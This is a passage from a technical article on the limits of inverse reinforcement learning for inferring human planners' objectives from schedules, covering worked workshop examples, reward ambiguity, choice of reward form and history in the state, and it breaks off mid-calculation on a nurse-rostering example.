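# Limits of inverse reinforcement learning for inferring human objectives from plans and schedules

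## Inferring an objective from someone's plans

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) refers to both the problem of working out what a person wants from a record of what they did and the methods that attempt it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a formula that gives a number to each situation or step, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead tries to infer the reward function from the behaviour. Researchers have tried it on helicopter pilots, taxi drivers and pedestrians. Schedules are difficult for IRL because much of what makes a schedule good (who has waited longest, whose turn it is, what the planner promised last week) depends on past events rather than the current situation.

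Suppose a hospital has fifteen years of operating-theatre lists, nearly all written by one senior nurse. The lists work, but nobody, including the nurse, can say exactly why. If a manager asks for her rule, she mentions urgency, surgeons' hours and not postponing anyone twice, then adds exceptions. She retires next year, and the hospital would like software that plans as she would. A factory with a veteran production planner is in the same position. Both places have plenty of what the field calls demonstrations (recorded sequences of a person's decisions), but they don't have the planner's objective (what she is trying to achieve, whether or not any formula captures it).

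People can often do a task well without being able to write down its objective. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as an example. They could drive competently but did not believe they could write a reward function for driving well, because they would have to set exact weights for factors such as following distance, speed, lane changes and pedestrians. They add in a footnote that the objective may be easy to state in English, and might simply be "personal happiness", but a computer cannot use that objective until someone defines happiness as a function of variables such as lane and speed.

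### One machine, three jobs

A small workshop example that can be worked through by hand introduces the terms. One machine has three jobs waiting at hour 0. Job A takes 4 hours and is due at hour 4, job B takes 2 hours and is due at hour 3, and job C takes 1 hour and is due at hour 6. The work adds up to 7 hours, so whichever job runs last will be late, and the planner can only choose which jobs are late.

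| Order | A late by | B late by | C late by | Total hours late | Jobs late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Researchers usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, call by far the most popular model in the field. A *state* is the situation when the planner makes a decision, here the hour and the jobs still to do. An *action* is a choice open to the planner in that state, here which remaining job to start. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after an action. In the workshop, every transition is certain. Starting B at hour 0 leads to hour 2 with A and C left. If B jammed the machine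 for an extra hour one day in ten, the same action would lead to hour 2 with probability 0.9 and to hour 3 with probability 0.1. The *reward* is a number for each state or step. For now, it is minus one for every hour a job is late, assigned to the step that runs the job.

A *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, also shrinks later rewards, which changes the ranking of schedules. The orders B, A, C and B, C, A each have 3 hours of lateness in total. With γ at 0.9 per decision, the first scores −2.61 and the second scores −2.43, because the second puts all its lateness at the end, where it counts for less. Everything below uses γ = 1.

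A *policy* is a rule that assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. It covers even the states the planner never reached. The *value* of an action is the total reward the planner can expect from taking it and then choosing as well as possible for the rest of the day.

The *Markov property* is the condition that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Suppose it is hour 3 and only A is left. The planner may have run B and then C, or C and then B, but both orders lead to the same state in the MDP, with the same future. This is fine if she cares only about machine hours. But suppose A's customer also had a late job yesterday, and the planner hates to keep anyone waiting twice in a row. The state includes the hour and the remaining jobs but not yesterday's delay, so no reward function on these states can express her reluctance.

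### What goes in and what comes out

An IRL method takes an MDP without its reward function, a set of demonstrations, and a model of how the person chooses, and returns a reward function. In Arora and Doshi's definition, this should be the one that "best explains" the observed behaviour, and the model of choice determines what that means. The simplest model assumes that the planner always chooses the best action, so a reward function explains the records if it makes every recorded decision optimal. However, a reward of zero everywhere always passes this test, because it makes all decisions optimal. The test also rejects the correct reward function if the planner makes even one mistake.

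The softmax choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality, deals with the slips. It is the assumption that a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a rationality factor β:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, and the sum runs over all actions available in $s$. At β = 0 the planner picks at random. As β grows, she picks the best action more reliably.

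In practice, people choose the form of the reward function first rather than search through all possible formulas. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes IRL as a search for the parameters of that function. For the workshop, we can use two *features*, or measured quantities used to compute the reward: the number of hours a job is late, and whether it is late at all. Each hour late reduces the reward by $w_1$, and each late job reduces it by a further $w_2$, where both weights are unknown.

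At hour 2, B is done and A and C remain. Starting A next ends the day with 3 hours of lateness spread over two jobs, while starting C next puts all 3 hours on one job. Total lateness is the same either way, so the value of starting C exceeds the value of starting A by exactly $w_2$. Suppose the records contain 100 such choices and the planner started C in 80 of them. Under the softmax model, the odds of 80 to 20 equal $e^{\beta w_2}$, so $\beta w_2 = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. If β is 1, avoiding one late job is worth about 1.39 units of reward to this planner.

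These hundred decisions cannot determine how many hours of lateness that equals, because $w_1$ dropped out of the comparison. They cannot determine β either, because only the product β$w_2$ appears in the formula. A planner with β = 2 and $w_2$ = 0.69 would leave the same records.

### From a conference abstract to taxi drivers

Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Arora and Doshi credit him with suggesting that IRL could supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. Economists had already studied related questions. Russell's reference list includes a 1978 paper by Sargent on estimating firms' demand for labour and a 1994 paper by Rust, titled as a question about whether people behave as the theory of optimal sequential decisions predicts.

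Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and found that there were many, a problem they called degeneracy. They proposed, as a heuristic, choosing the reward function that most widely separates the observed policy from other policies. Two of their three algorithms need the person's entire policy. The third needs only a finite set of recorded trajectories, which is all that a hospital could provide.

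Abbeel and Ng then found a way to match an expert's performance without knowing the true reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals. A policy that matches the expert's expected totals therefore has the same value as the expert's policy, whatever the weights are. If workshop software produced schedules that averaged the same hours late and the same number of late jobs as the planner's, it would do exactly as well as she does by her own standard, even if nobody knew $w_1$ or $w_2$. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It repeats these steps with the new policy included until the margin is negligible.

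Abbeel and Ng tested their method in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. Judging by eye, the software picked up each style. In one style, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The learned weights were −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right, although the style made no distinction between those lanes. Abbeel and Ng guarantee only the software's performance, not the accuracy of the weights. That is enough for someone who wants software that drives like the demonstrator, but the weights may not show what the demonstrator cares about.

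Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to real people, who make mistakes. Many distributions over plans can match the same feature totals, so they chose the one that adds no further preferences. This is a softmax over whole plans, in which the probability of a plan rises exponentially with its reward. Their data covered over 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers in a network of more than 300,000 road segments, with 22 features such as road type and hard left turns. On trips that the method had not seen, its predicted route shared 78.8% of the distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% when they assumed that drivers take the fastest route. The gain is statistically significant, but the simpler assumption already accounted for most of the overlap.

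Ziebart and colleagues also objected to earlier methods that applied the softmax to one decision at a time, as in the workshop calculation above. Applying it to whole schedules gives different probabilities. Set $w_1$ = 1, $w_2$ = 0 and β = 1, so that three of the six orders tie at 3 hours late. A softmax over whole schedules gives each of the three a probability of 26%. A softmax over single decisions gives the order C, B, A 37% and the other two 21% each, because after C the planner has one clearly better next job, while after B she has two equally good ones that split the probability. The two versions were closer on the taxi data, at 78.8% and 77.3% of the distance. A follow-up paper, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009), extended the approach to settings where actions have uncertain results and included preliminary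 experiments on how people use their time, which is closer to scheduling.

### Why not just copy the planner?

Copying a planner's choices is easier than inferring their objective. The software could note that the planner usually starts C at hour 2 when A and C are left, and do the same. But an objective should still apply in situations where the planner's usual choices no longer achieve it.

Suppose the workshop buys better tooling and job A now takes 2 hours instead of 4. At hour 2, after B, the state is the same as before, with the same two jobs left. Software that copies the planner therefore starts C, and A finishes an hour late. Software that has her reward function works out the consequences afresh, starts A, and finishes every job on time. Arora and Doshi make the general argument, which they trace to Russell, that even a slight change in how the environment responds can make a learned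 policy useless, while the reward function stays the same. A reward function is also often easier to specify than every step of a task, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) observe.

Abbeel and Ng have some experimental support for it. In a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, they compared their method with one that repeats the expert's action in any state from the demonstrations and acts at random elsewhere. The copying method needed far more demonstrations to come near the expert's performance. The test favored their method, though, because they built the true reward from the same features they gave the learner. They also describe the claim that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" as a presupposition of the whole field, which seems accurate.

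The inferred reward function carries over, including its errors. Perhaps the planner started C at hour 2 because she likes to finish that customer's job quickly, and she never considered the number of late jobs. That explains the 80 choices in a hundred just as well, and she would still start C with the new tooling. Records from the old workshop cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but watching her in the new one for a few weeks could. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a related 2022 proof that demonstrations from several environments guarantee transfer if the environments' transition probabilities differ enough (the exact condition is linear independence), even when the data do not fully determine the reward.

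### What someone has to assume beforehand

The first assumption is the form of the reward. The traditional choice is a weighted sum of features, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes newer methods that use deep neural networks to allow for more complicated relations. In the workshop example, a poorly chosen form can lead to the wrong objective. Suppose the planner most wants to avoid keeping any one customer waiting long. At hour 2 she prefers to start A, because the longest delay is then 2 hours instead of 3. If she starts A 80% of the time, the two-feature formula can fit her choices only with $w_2$ = −1.39, which would mean that she likes jobs to be late.

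The modeller also has to decide what the state contains. Ziebart and colleagues note that a model that covers only part of the relevant state often cannot describe the observed behaviour properly. In scheduling, the missing part is often history, such as yesterday's late job, or who worked the last two nights when a rule says nobody works three in a row.

The remaining issue is the choice model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that IRL assumes people act directly on their reward, even when this is a clumsy way to convey what they want. For example, asking for coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making it at eight for several days while a machine watches. The problem in the workshop's records is simpler, because the figure of 1.39 depends on treating the 20 mornings on which A went first as random lapses by one person. If all 20 were Mondays,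 when a trainee drew up the plan, then the planner herself chose C every time, and no finite value of $w_2$ is large enough to fit her choices.

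## Choosing the form of the reward function

People fix the form of a reward function in advance because a planner's records, however long, are consistent with infinitely many reward functions. The condition that Ng and Russell gave for a policy to be optimal, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, shows how much the form has to narrow the choice.

### Ng and Russell's condition

Give each state one number and write the numbers as a column $R$. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of transition probabilities when the planner follows her policy π, with one row per state, and let $P_a$ be the same table when she takes action $a$ instead. Her policy is optimal exactly when

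$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the inequality must hold in every row.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) derive this condition in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$. This rearranges to $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$, which requires γ below 1, unlike the workshop sums so far. Suppose the planner departs from her policy once, by taking action $a$. She collects the same reward for the present state, but the states she reaches next are worth $P_a V$ on average instead of $P_\pi V$. Her policy is optimal if no such departure increases the value she can expect, which means $P_\pi V \ge P_a V$. Substituting the expression for $V$ gives the condition.

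Suppose a workshop starts each day either up to date or behind. Overtime guarantees that it will be up to date tomorrow, going home on time guarantees that it will be behind, and the planner orders overtime every day. Both states lead to the same future under her policy, so their values differ only by today's reward. Her policy is therefore optimal whenever the reward for being up to date is at least as large as the reward for being behind, and only then. Rewards of 1 and 0 meet this condition, as do 100 and 0, 5 and 5, and −3 and −50. None of these can express a dislike of overtime, because the rewards are assigned to states and overtime is an action.

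A reward of zero in both states also satisfies the inequalities, as it does in every problem. Any positive multiple of a solution $R$ is also a solution, and so is the sum of any two solutions. The solutions therefore form a cone with its tip at zero reward. Observing the planner in more states can remove parts of the cone, but it never rules out zero reward.

A reward that can depend on the move from one state to the next allows even more freedom. Given any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns each state a number, we can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole plan, the added terms cancel in pairs. If the finished state has potential zero, only minus the potential of the starting state remains. This is the same for every plan, so the best plan does not change. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that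 this *potential shaping* always leaves optimal policies unchanged. They also proved, conversely, that any change to the reward other than shaping and positive rescaling may lead to a suboptimal policy unless one assumes more about the MDP.

In the three-job workshop, with γ back at 1, suppose Φ is 2 whenever job B is done and other work remains, and 0 otherwise. The new reward adds 2 when B is finished anywhere but last, then subtracts it when the day's final job is finished. All six orders keep their old totals. But anyone who read the reward one step at a time would conclude that the planner favours B's customer, and software that planned only as far as lunchtime might schedule B early to gain the extra 2.

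Allowing for slips does not rule out shaping, because under the softmax choice model, shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), which cancels out of the formula. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that even a fully known softmax policy determines the reward function only up to shaping and one other change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the action's average reward. Suppose again that job B jams the machine one day in ten. One reward function gives −1 for starting B, whether or not the machine jams. Another gives 0 for a clean run and −10 for a jam. Both give −1 on average, so both predict the same choices.

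*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. The 2024 proof shows that all the reward functions compatible with a softmax policy rank policies in the same order, as long as the transition probabilities don't change. Software for the same workshop, with the same jam rate, can therefore use either charge for B. But if the machine ages and B jams one day in five, the first reward function still charges 1 on average while the second charges 2, and the two can recommend different schedules.

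### States that the records never reach

Those results assume that the learner knows the planner's policy in every state, but no hospital or factory has records of every state. Suppose the workshop handled 20 jobs a day instead of three. If the machine never stands idle, the set of remaining jobs determines the time, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible states. In 15 years of 250 working days each, the workshop would make 75,000 decisions. Even if the same 20 jobs arrived every morning and no state came up twice, the records would cover only about 7% of the states.

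The form of the reward function determines the reward in the other 93%, which the data don't cover. Arora and Doshi describe this as the challenge of generalizing correctly from data that often cover only a fraction of the space. Two people who choose different forms can therefore fit the same records equally well and end up with software that behaves differently on an unusual day.

### One number per state

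The most flexible form is a table with a separate reward for each state. It assumes nothing about how states resemble each other, so a decision made with jobs A and C left gives very little information about the reward with A and D left. Ng and Russell chose among the many tables that satisfy their condition by combining a preference for a wide margin with a penalty on the size of the rewards, neither of which comes from the planner. The penalty tends to set rewards to zero where the data give no reason for another value.

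Zhu and colleagues recently turned this method into a short program for standard optimization software and tested it on a 16 by 16 grid, giving it the optimal action in every cell. The recovered reward table had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean the same up to scale, and a random table would score around 0), and its best action matched the original in 94% of the cells. The result was good, but the action was still wrong in about 15 of the 256 cells, even though the data were complete, the expert made no mistakes, and the chosen form could represent the true reward.

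### A weighted sum of features

With a weighted sum, a handful of weights sets the reward in all million states. The number of demonstrations needed then depends on the number of features and not on the number of states. Abbeel and Ng proved that it suffices to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations, where $k$ is the number of features, ε is the tolerated shortfall from the expert's performance, and δ is the tolerated chance of missing that target. For two features, γ = 0.9, a shortfall of a tenth of the largest possible total, and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 1,750 schedules. With twenty features it is nearly 27,000. The hospital with 3,750 operating lists could afford the first but not the second, at least if it wanted the guarantee.

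*Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) explicitly makes a strong assumption that the expert's intent is a combination of a known set of features. When that combination is a weighted sum, it also implies constant rates of exchange between features. For example, if being an hour late is as bad as two hours of overtime, that ratio is the same on a quiet Tuesday and in the week before Christmas, and for the first hour and the fortieth.

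A weighted sum of features can fail to represent even simple preferences. Suppose a planner minds a late job only if the customer's contract has a penalty clause, and the formula has one feature for "late" and another for "penalty clause". Late jobs without a clause must score the same as punctual ones, so the weight on "late" has to be zero. By the same reasoning, so does the weight on "penalty clause". But then a late job with a clause also scores the same as a punctual one. Vroman built a test problem with this structure (a reward for cells that are both red and striped) and a harder one in which exactly one of two facts must hold. She replaced the weighted sum with an interchangeable learning component, such as a decision tree or a neural network.

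The fitting method also adds assumptions. Abbeel and Ng's margin method limits the weight vector to a length of at most 1, so the units of the features matter. Recording lateness in minutes instead of hours makes that feature sixty times larger, so a small weight on it has a much greater effect on the reward. Arora and Doshi cite a proof that the accuracy of IRL depends closely on how the features are scaled. The maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues has no margin to maximize, but someone still has to choose which feature totals it should match.

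Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is only roughly a weighted sum, assuming that form reduces performance only slightly. If the true reward differs from the best weighted sum by some residual in each state, their algorithm does worse than the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest residual. However, the guarantee covers only performance in the environment of the demonstrations, and a large residual in even one state weakens it.

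Collecting more data does not correct a reward function of the wrong form. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for weighted sums the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, so four times as many schedules roughly halve the error. Their measure of error largely discounts differences in the weights that the data cannot determine. The result holds even when no choice of weights reproduces the expert's behaviour. The error is then the distance from the weights that come closest to reproducing it, so more schedules make the estimate of those weights more precise but do not make them describe the expert any better.

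### A planner who balances two costs

The following example has just three schedules and two features. A planner chooses between them every week:

| Schedule | Hours late | Overtime hours | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Z | 10 | 0 | 10 |

She wants neither the customers nor the staff to suffer too much, so she minimizes the larger number and picks Y.

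Suppose we fit a weighted cost to her choices, with weight $a$ on hours late and $b$ on overtime. X costs 10b, Y costs 6a + 6b, and Z costs 10a. For Y to cost no more than X, $a$ can be at most two thirds of $b$. For Y to cost no more than Z, $b$ can be at most two thirds of $a$. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, so if the weights can't be negative, both must be zero. This is because the midpoint of X and Z, (5, 5), has fewer hours late and less overtime than Y, but any weighted cost that rates Y below both X and Z must also rate Y below their midpoint.

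If the weights can take either sign, a solution exists. With $a$ = $b$ = −1, X and Z each have a cost of −10 and Y has the lowest cost, −12. According to this fit, the planner likes lateness and overtime and picks Y because it has the highest total of the two.

The softmax version appears to fit even better. Suppose she picks Y in 80% of weeks and X and Z in 10% each. Setting both weights to −1.04 reproduces these frequencies exactly, so checking the predictions against her record would reveal no error. Now suppose a fourth schedule, W, runs 12 hours late and needs 12 hours of overtime. The planner would rank it last, but software using the fitted weights would rank it first.

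Adding max(late, overtime) as a third feature fixes the form of the reward function. With a penalty of 0.52 on the new feature and zero on the old ones, the model again gives Y a probability of 80%, and it ranks W last. However, someone has to think of the feature, and nothing in the original fit suggests it. The three schedules also don't determine the weights, because the old absurd weights still fit perfectly with zero on the new feature. Ruling them out requires either assuming that nobody likes lateness or overtime for its own sake or observing a week in which the planner turns down W.

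Adding W to the schedules she could have chosen but did not rules out the negative weights in the two-feature fit, and zero for both is again the only solution to the inequalities. The same wrong form can therefore produce weights with reversed signs or weights of zero, depending on which rejected schedules the modeller includes. Weighted costs are common in production planning, where the constraints determine which schedules were rejected.

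### Gaussian processes and neural networks

Levine, Koltun and Popović argue in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* that a good set of features for a weighted sum may not be known. Their method keeps the features but lets the reward be almost any smooth function of them. It models the reward with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. The Gaussian process uses a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the rewards of two states should agree given the distance between their features. States with similar features get similar rewards, and the method learns from the data where the reward rises and falls.

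The method stores reward values at a limited set of points, typically the feature values of the states in the demonstrations, and uses the kernel to estimate the reward in all other states. It searches for stored values that make the demonstrations likely under the maximum-entropy choice model without making the reward function needlessly complicated. It also learns a relevance weight for each feature, and a weight of zero removes the feature. The search can fail when these weights shrink towards zero, because two stored points can then become duplicates and the score goes to infinity. Levine and colleagues added a further prior (a statement of what is plausible before seeing any data) to prevent this.

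Levine and colleagues tried the method on a simulated highway where the driver should go fast except near police cars. The penalty depends on speed and police presence together, much like the penalty clause above. The Gaussian process learned it from human demonstrations, while two earlier methods did not capture it accurately. The researchers also trained on one grid with coloured objects and tested on ten others. They explain that the earlier methods did badly in transfer tests because those methods had not expressed the reward in terms of the correct features. But the new method had the correct features among its inputs, along with some distractors.

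Smoothness is also an assumption, and it can fail for the planner who balances two costs. Suppose a Gaussian process is given rewards of 1 for Y and −1 for both X and Z, and treats schedules as similar when they lie within about 5 hours of each other. It then estimates W's reward at 0.35, which is correctly below Y but well above X and Z, although W is the worst of the four. W is far from anything in the records, so the estimate moves back towards the prior average of zero. Without the formula, the prior determines the rewards inferred for unfamiliar schedules.

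Neural networks also do without a fixed kernel. Arora and Doshi describe how Wulfmeier and colleagues trained one with the maximum-entropy method. They calculated how often the planner should pass through each kind of state under the current reward function, and used the difference between that frequency and the recorded one to adjust the network. Finn and colleagues later did this without a known transition model, by sampling behaviour and improving the sampler as the reward improved. A network's assumptions are harder to write down, because its behaviour in states without data depends on the combination of inputs, architecture and training procedure its designers choose. Nobody can inspect a network as directly as a reward function with two weights, so one that had learned to reward overtime might go unnoticed for a long time.

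A Bayesian treatment at least makes the assumption explicit. Ramachandran and Amir combine a prior over reward functions with the evidence of the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer. But if two reward functions differ only by potential shaping, any record is equally probable under both, so even a million schedules leave their relative odds the same as in the prior.

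### Language models that write the reward

A newer approach is to have a language model propose the features. *ELEMENTAL* (2024), a system for teaching robots, prompts a language model to act as a "feature engineer". Given a task description and a demonstration, the model writes a function that computes features from the robot's observations. IRL then finds the weights. This addresses the weakness in the X, Y, Z example, since a language model may well propose max(late, overtime) where a busy engineer would not. The reward is still a weighted sum, and the features can use only the variables the environment provides.

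*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having the language model write the whole reward function as Python code. The model starts with expert demonstrations and random behaviour, and writes a first batch of programs meant to give high scores to the expert's states and low scores to the others. An evolutionary search then improves the programs. In each round, the model receives a program, some states that the program scored incorrectly and their scores, and writes a revised version. The search keeps the programs that best separate expert states from the rest. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains an agent using the best program as the reward, and the agent's behaviour is added to the negative examples for the next search.

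The method gave good but uneven results when Sapora and colleagues tested it on simulated robots without telling the language model anything about the environment. On Ant, a four-legged walker, training on reward programs written with GPT-4o led to an average score of 5,707, compared with 6,239 for training on the true reward and 4,308 for AIRL, a neural-network method given 200 demonstrations. On Humanoid, AIRL did better than the written programs, scoring 6,512 to their 5,809. Recovering each reward took about 2,000 calls to a language model.

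For someone working from past schedules, the attraction of a reward function written as code is that a manager could read it and spot a line that rewards overtime. The approach of Sapora and colleagues removes the hand-written formula but keeps many other design choices, although they present it as free of task descriptions and domain-specific design assumptions. The function takes a single state as its input and returns one number, and the total reward is the sum of those numbers over time. It therefore cannot take account of yesterday's delay unless someone has put that delay into the state. The same goes for the hours late and overtime so far in the X, Y, Z example.

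The scoring rule for programs is also fixed, and it depends on which schedules the expert's are compared with. Random schedules start jobs in poor orders and leave urgent work until last, so a program could distinguish them from an expert's schedules by checking for basic competence, without capturing the trade-offs that make the expert good. Later rounds should help, because their negative examples come from software that has already learned basic competence.

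Finally, several short programs may fit equally well. One that returns minus the larger of lateness and overtime picks Y. Another returns minus the difference between them, which would suit a planner who likes the two numbers to be equal. It also picks Y, but rates W just as highly. If the language model writes the first program, that is probably because more people in its training text think that way. This tendency is a prior over human objectives, and probably a better one than most engineers would write, but nobody chose it and it may not fit the veteran planner.

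### Does IRL need a form in advance?

Inverse reinforcement learning needs some restriction on which reward functions count, but it doesn't need a formula with named terms. Researchers have recovered useful rewards without one using Gaussian processes, neural networks and language models.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a reward function can explain any policy perfectly if it sets each action's reward to the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives that action. The planner described earlier, with jobs A and C left at hour 2, started C in 80 cases out of 100. Her reward for starting C there would be ln 0.8, or −0.22, and her reward for starting A would be ln 0.2, or −1.61. A maximum-entropy planner with these rewards chooses C exactly 80% of the time, but the rewards contain nothing except her habits. When new tooling shortens job A, this reward function still favours C,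 just as software that copied her would. Inferring a reward function improves on copying only when a constraint rules out this solution, for example by requiring the reward to depend on lateness and not on how often she starts C.

Even with the flexible methods, people still choose the inputs and some preference among functions that fit equally well, and they nearly always assume that the reward is a sum over time steps. Skalse and colleagues note that people commonly respond to ambiguity by adding assumptions until only one reward function is left. They recommend describing the whole set that remains under assumptions one is prepared to defend. This seems more honest for a hospital, since the assumptions that single out one reward function are often made for computational convenience.

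### Signs of a wrong form

Weights near zero can mean that the reward function has the wrong form. Zhu and colleagues describe a simulated snake that chases a reward on a grid. Each time the snake arrives, the reward reappears somewhere else, so the snake may cross the same cell going left on one trip and right on the next. No single table of rewards explains both moves, and the method will probably return zero everywhere. They therefore split the record at hand-supplied points, where the target moved, and fitted each piece separately. Too heavy a penalty on large rewards can also produce zeros. Zhu and colleagues calculate the exact penalty strength above which their method returns zero whatever the expert does, so it is worth lowering the penalty before concluding that the form is wrong. A weight will also be zero if the planner is indifferent to that feature.

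*Implausible signs.* A fitted reward function that implies a planner prefers being late is suspect, even if it predicts well. An implausible sign is weaker evidence of a problem when two features rise and fall together in the records, because the fit can then trade one weight against the other with little effect on its predictions. Forcing every weight to have a sensible sign hides the symptom. In the X, Y, Z example, this constraint turns an absurd fit into an uninformative one, which is at least easier to recognize as uninformative.

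*Weights that change between data sets.* Suppose a planner minimizes the larger of two numbers, hours late and hours of overtime. In winter she chooses a schedule with 7 hours of each over one with 1 hour late and 8 of overtime. A weighted sum can explain this only if the weight on overtime is at least six times the weight on lateness. In summer she chooses 7 hours of each over 8 hours late and 1 of overtime, which requires the weight on lateness to be at least six times the weight on overtime. The weights have to change even though her objective has not. Fitting both seasons together would hide this contradiction by producing intermediate weights, so it makes sense to fit them separately first.

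The weights can also change because the planner has changed her mind or a new manager has told her to cut overtime. Or she may be giving priority to a customer who had to wait last month, in which case no formula will fit until the state includes last month's delays.

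## Deciding what the state has to remember

Even the most flexible reward function can use only what the state contains, so the modeler has to decide which past events to include in the state before knowing the objective. Past events can matter in three places in a Markov decision process. People often confuse the three, although they cause different problems and need different fixes.

### Where history gets in

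The next state may depend on history. Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, in *Apprenticeship Scheduling*, study anti-ship missile defence, where a crew launches decoys to draw missiles away from the ship. How well a decoy works depends on when and where the crew launched all the earlier ones, because those have already changed the missiles' courses. A state that includes only the number of missiles still in the air is not enough to predict what the next decoy will do. The same problem arises in a workshop if a machine jams more often the longer it goes without cleaning and the state omits when it was last cleaned.

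The permitted actions may also depend on history. If varnish has to dry before the next job, whether the planner may start that job depends on when the varnishing ended. Gombolay and colleagues define this with wait constraints. Task $i$ becomes available at time $t$ once

$$t \ge f_j + W_{ji}$$

for every task $j$ it has to wait for, where $f_j$ is the time at which $j$ finished and $W_{ji}$ is the required wait.

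Finally, the reward may depend on history. A ward manager might dislike giving a nurse two night shifts in a row but have no objection to either shift alone, so the second shift is worse only because the nurse also worked the first.

A wrong transition model gives actions the wrong values in the softmax formula. With a wrong list of permitted actions, the formula treats actions the planner could not take as ones she rejected. People can often correct both errors without knowing her objective, by timing the machine or reading the label on the varnish tin. But they can't look up which past events belong in the reward, because the reward is what they are trying to infer.

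### A job that has to wait

Suppose job B cannot start until two hours after job A ends, and the planner checks the machine every two hours. On each of five days, she finds A just finished and leaves the machine idle, then returns two hours later and starts B. If the state records only "A finished", all ten visits share the same state, and she starts B in half of them. Under the softmax model, choosing two actions equally often means that they have the same value, so she appears indifferent between starting B and leaving the machine idle, even though she started B as soon as it was permitted every time.

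The size of the error depends on how often she looks in, even though her objective stays the same. With hourly visits, she idles twice for every start, and the fit gives idling an advantage of ln 2, or 0.69, if β is 1. With half-hourly visits, she idles four times for every start, and the advantage doubles to 1.39.

Adding a clock to the state that shows the hours since A ended fixes this. At zero hours, idling is her only option in the model, so those five visits no longer count as choices. At two hours she may start B, and she does so all five times. The modeller also has to add the rule for when B may start. With the clock alone, her early idling would be fitted as a preference, and the software would keep waiting two hours after A even if the workshop switched to a varnish that dries in twenty minutes.

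Clocks are expensive. In quarter-hour steps, a clock that runs from zero to two hours has nine values. With 20 jobs and ten such clocks, the number of states can reach

$$2^{20} \times 9^{10} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}.$$

A table with one eight-byte number for each would fill about 29 million gigabytes.

Tracking the clock only when it matters greatly reduces the number of states. Suppose the 20 jobs form ten pairs, and in each pair the second job has to wait for the first. The clock matters only between the end of the first job and the start of the second. Each pair is then in one of 11 conditions: neither job done, the first done with one of nine clock readings, or both done. Ten pairs give 11¹⁰ states, or about 26 billion, which is some 140,000 times fewer and loses nothing that affects the waits. If lateness counts, the state must also include the hour, because the remaining jobs don't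 determine the time if the machine sometimes stands idle. Even 26 billion states is a lot for IRL, since the 75,000 decisions in the workshop's 15 years of records would reach at most three in every million.

### Two nurses and two nights

Kim and Lee cover the Monday and Tuesday night shifts on a ward. The manager wants each of them to work one night and does not mind who goes first, so Kim–Lee and Lee–Kim are fair rosters, and Kim–Kim and Lee–Lee are unfair.

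Suppose the reward gives each shift its own number, $m_K$ or $m_L$ for Monday and $t_K$ or $t_L$ for Tuesday. The two fair rosters together score

$$(m_K + t_L) + (m_L + t_K),$$

and the two unfair ones together score

$$(m_K + t_K) + (m_L + t_L).$$

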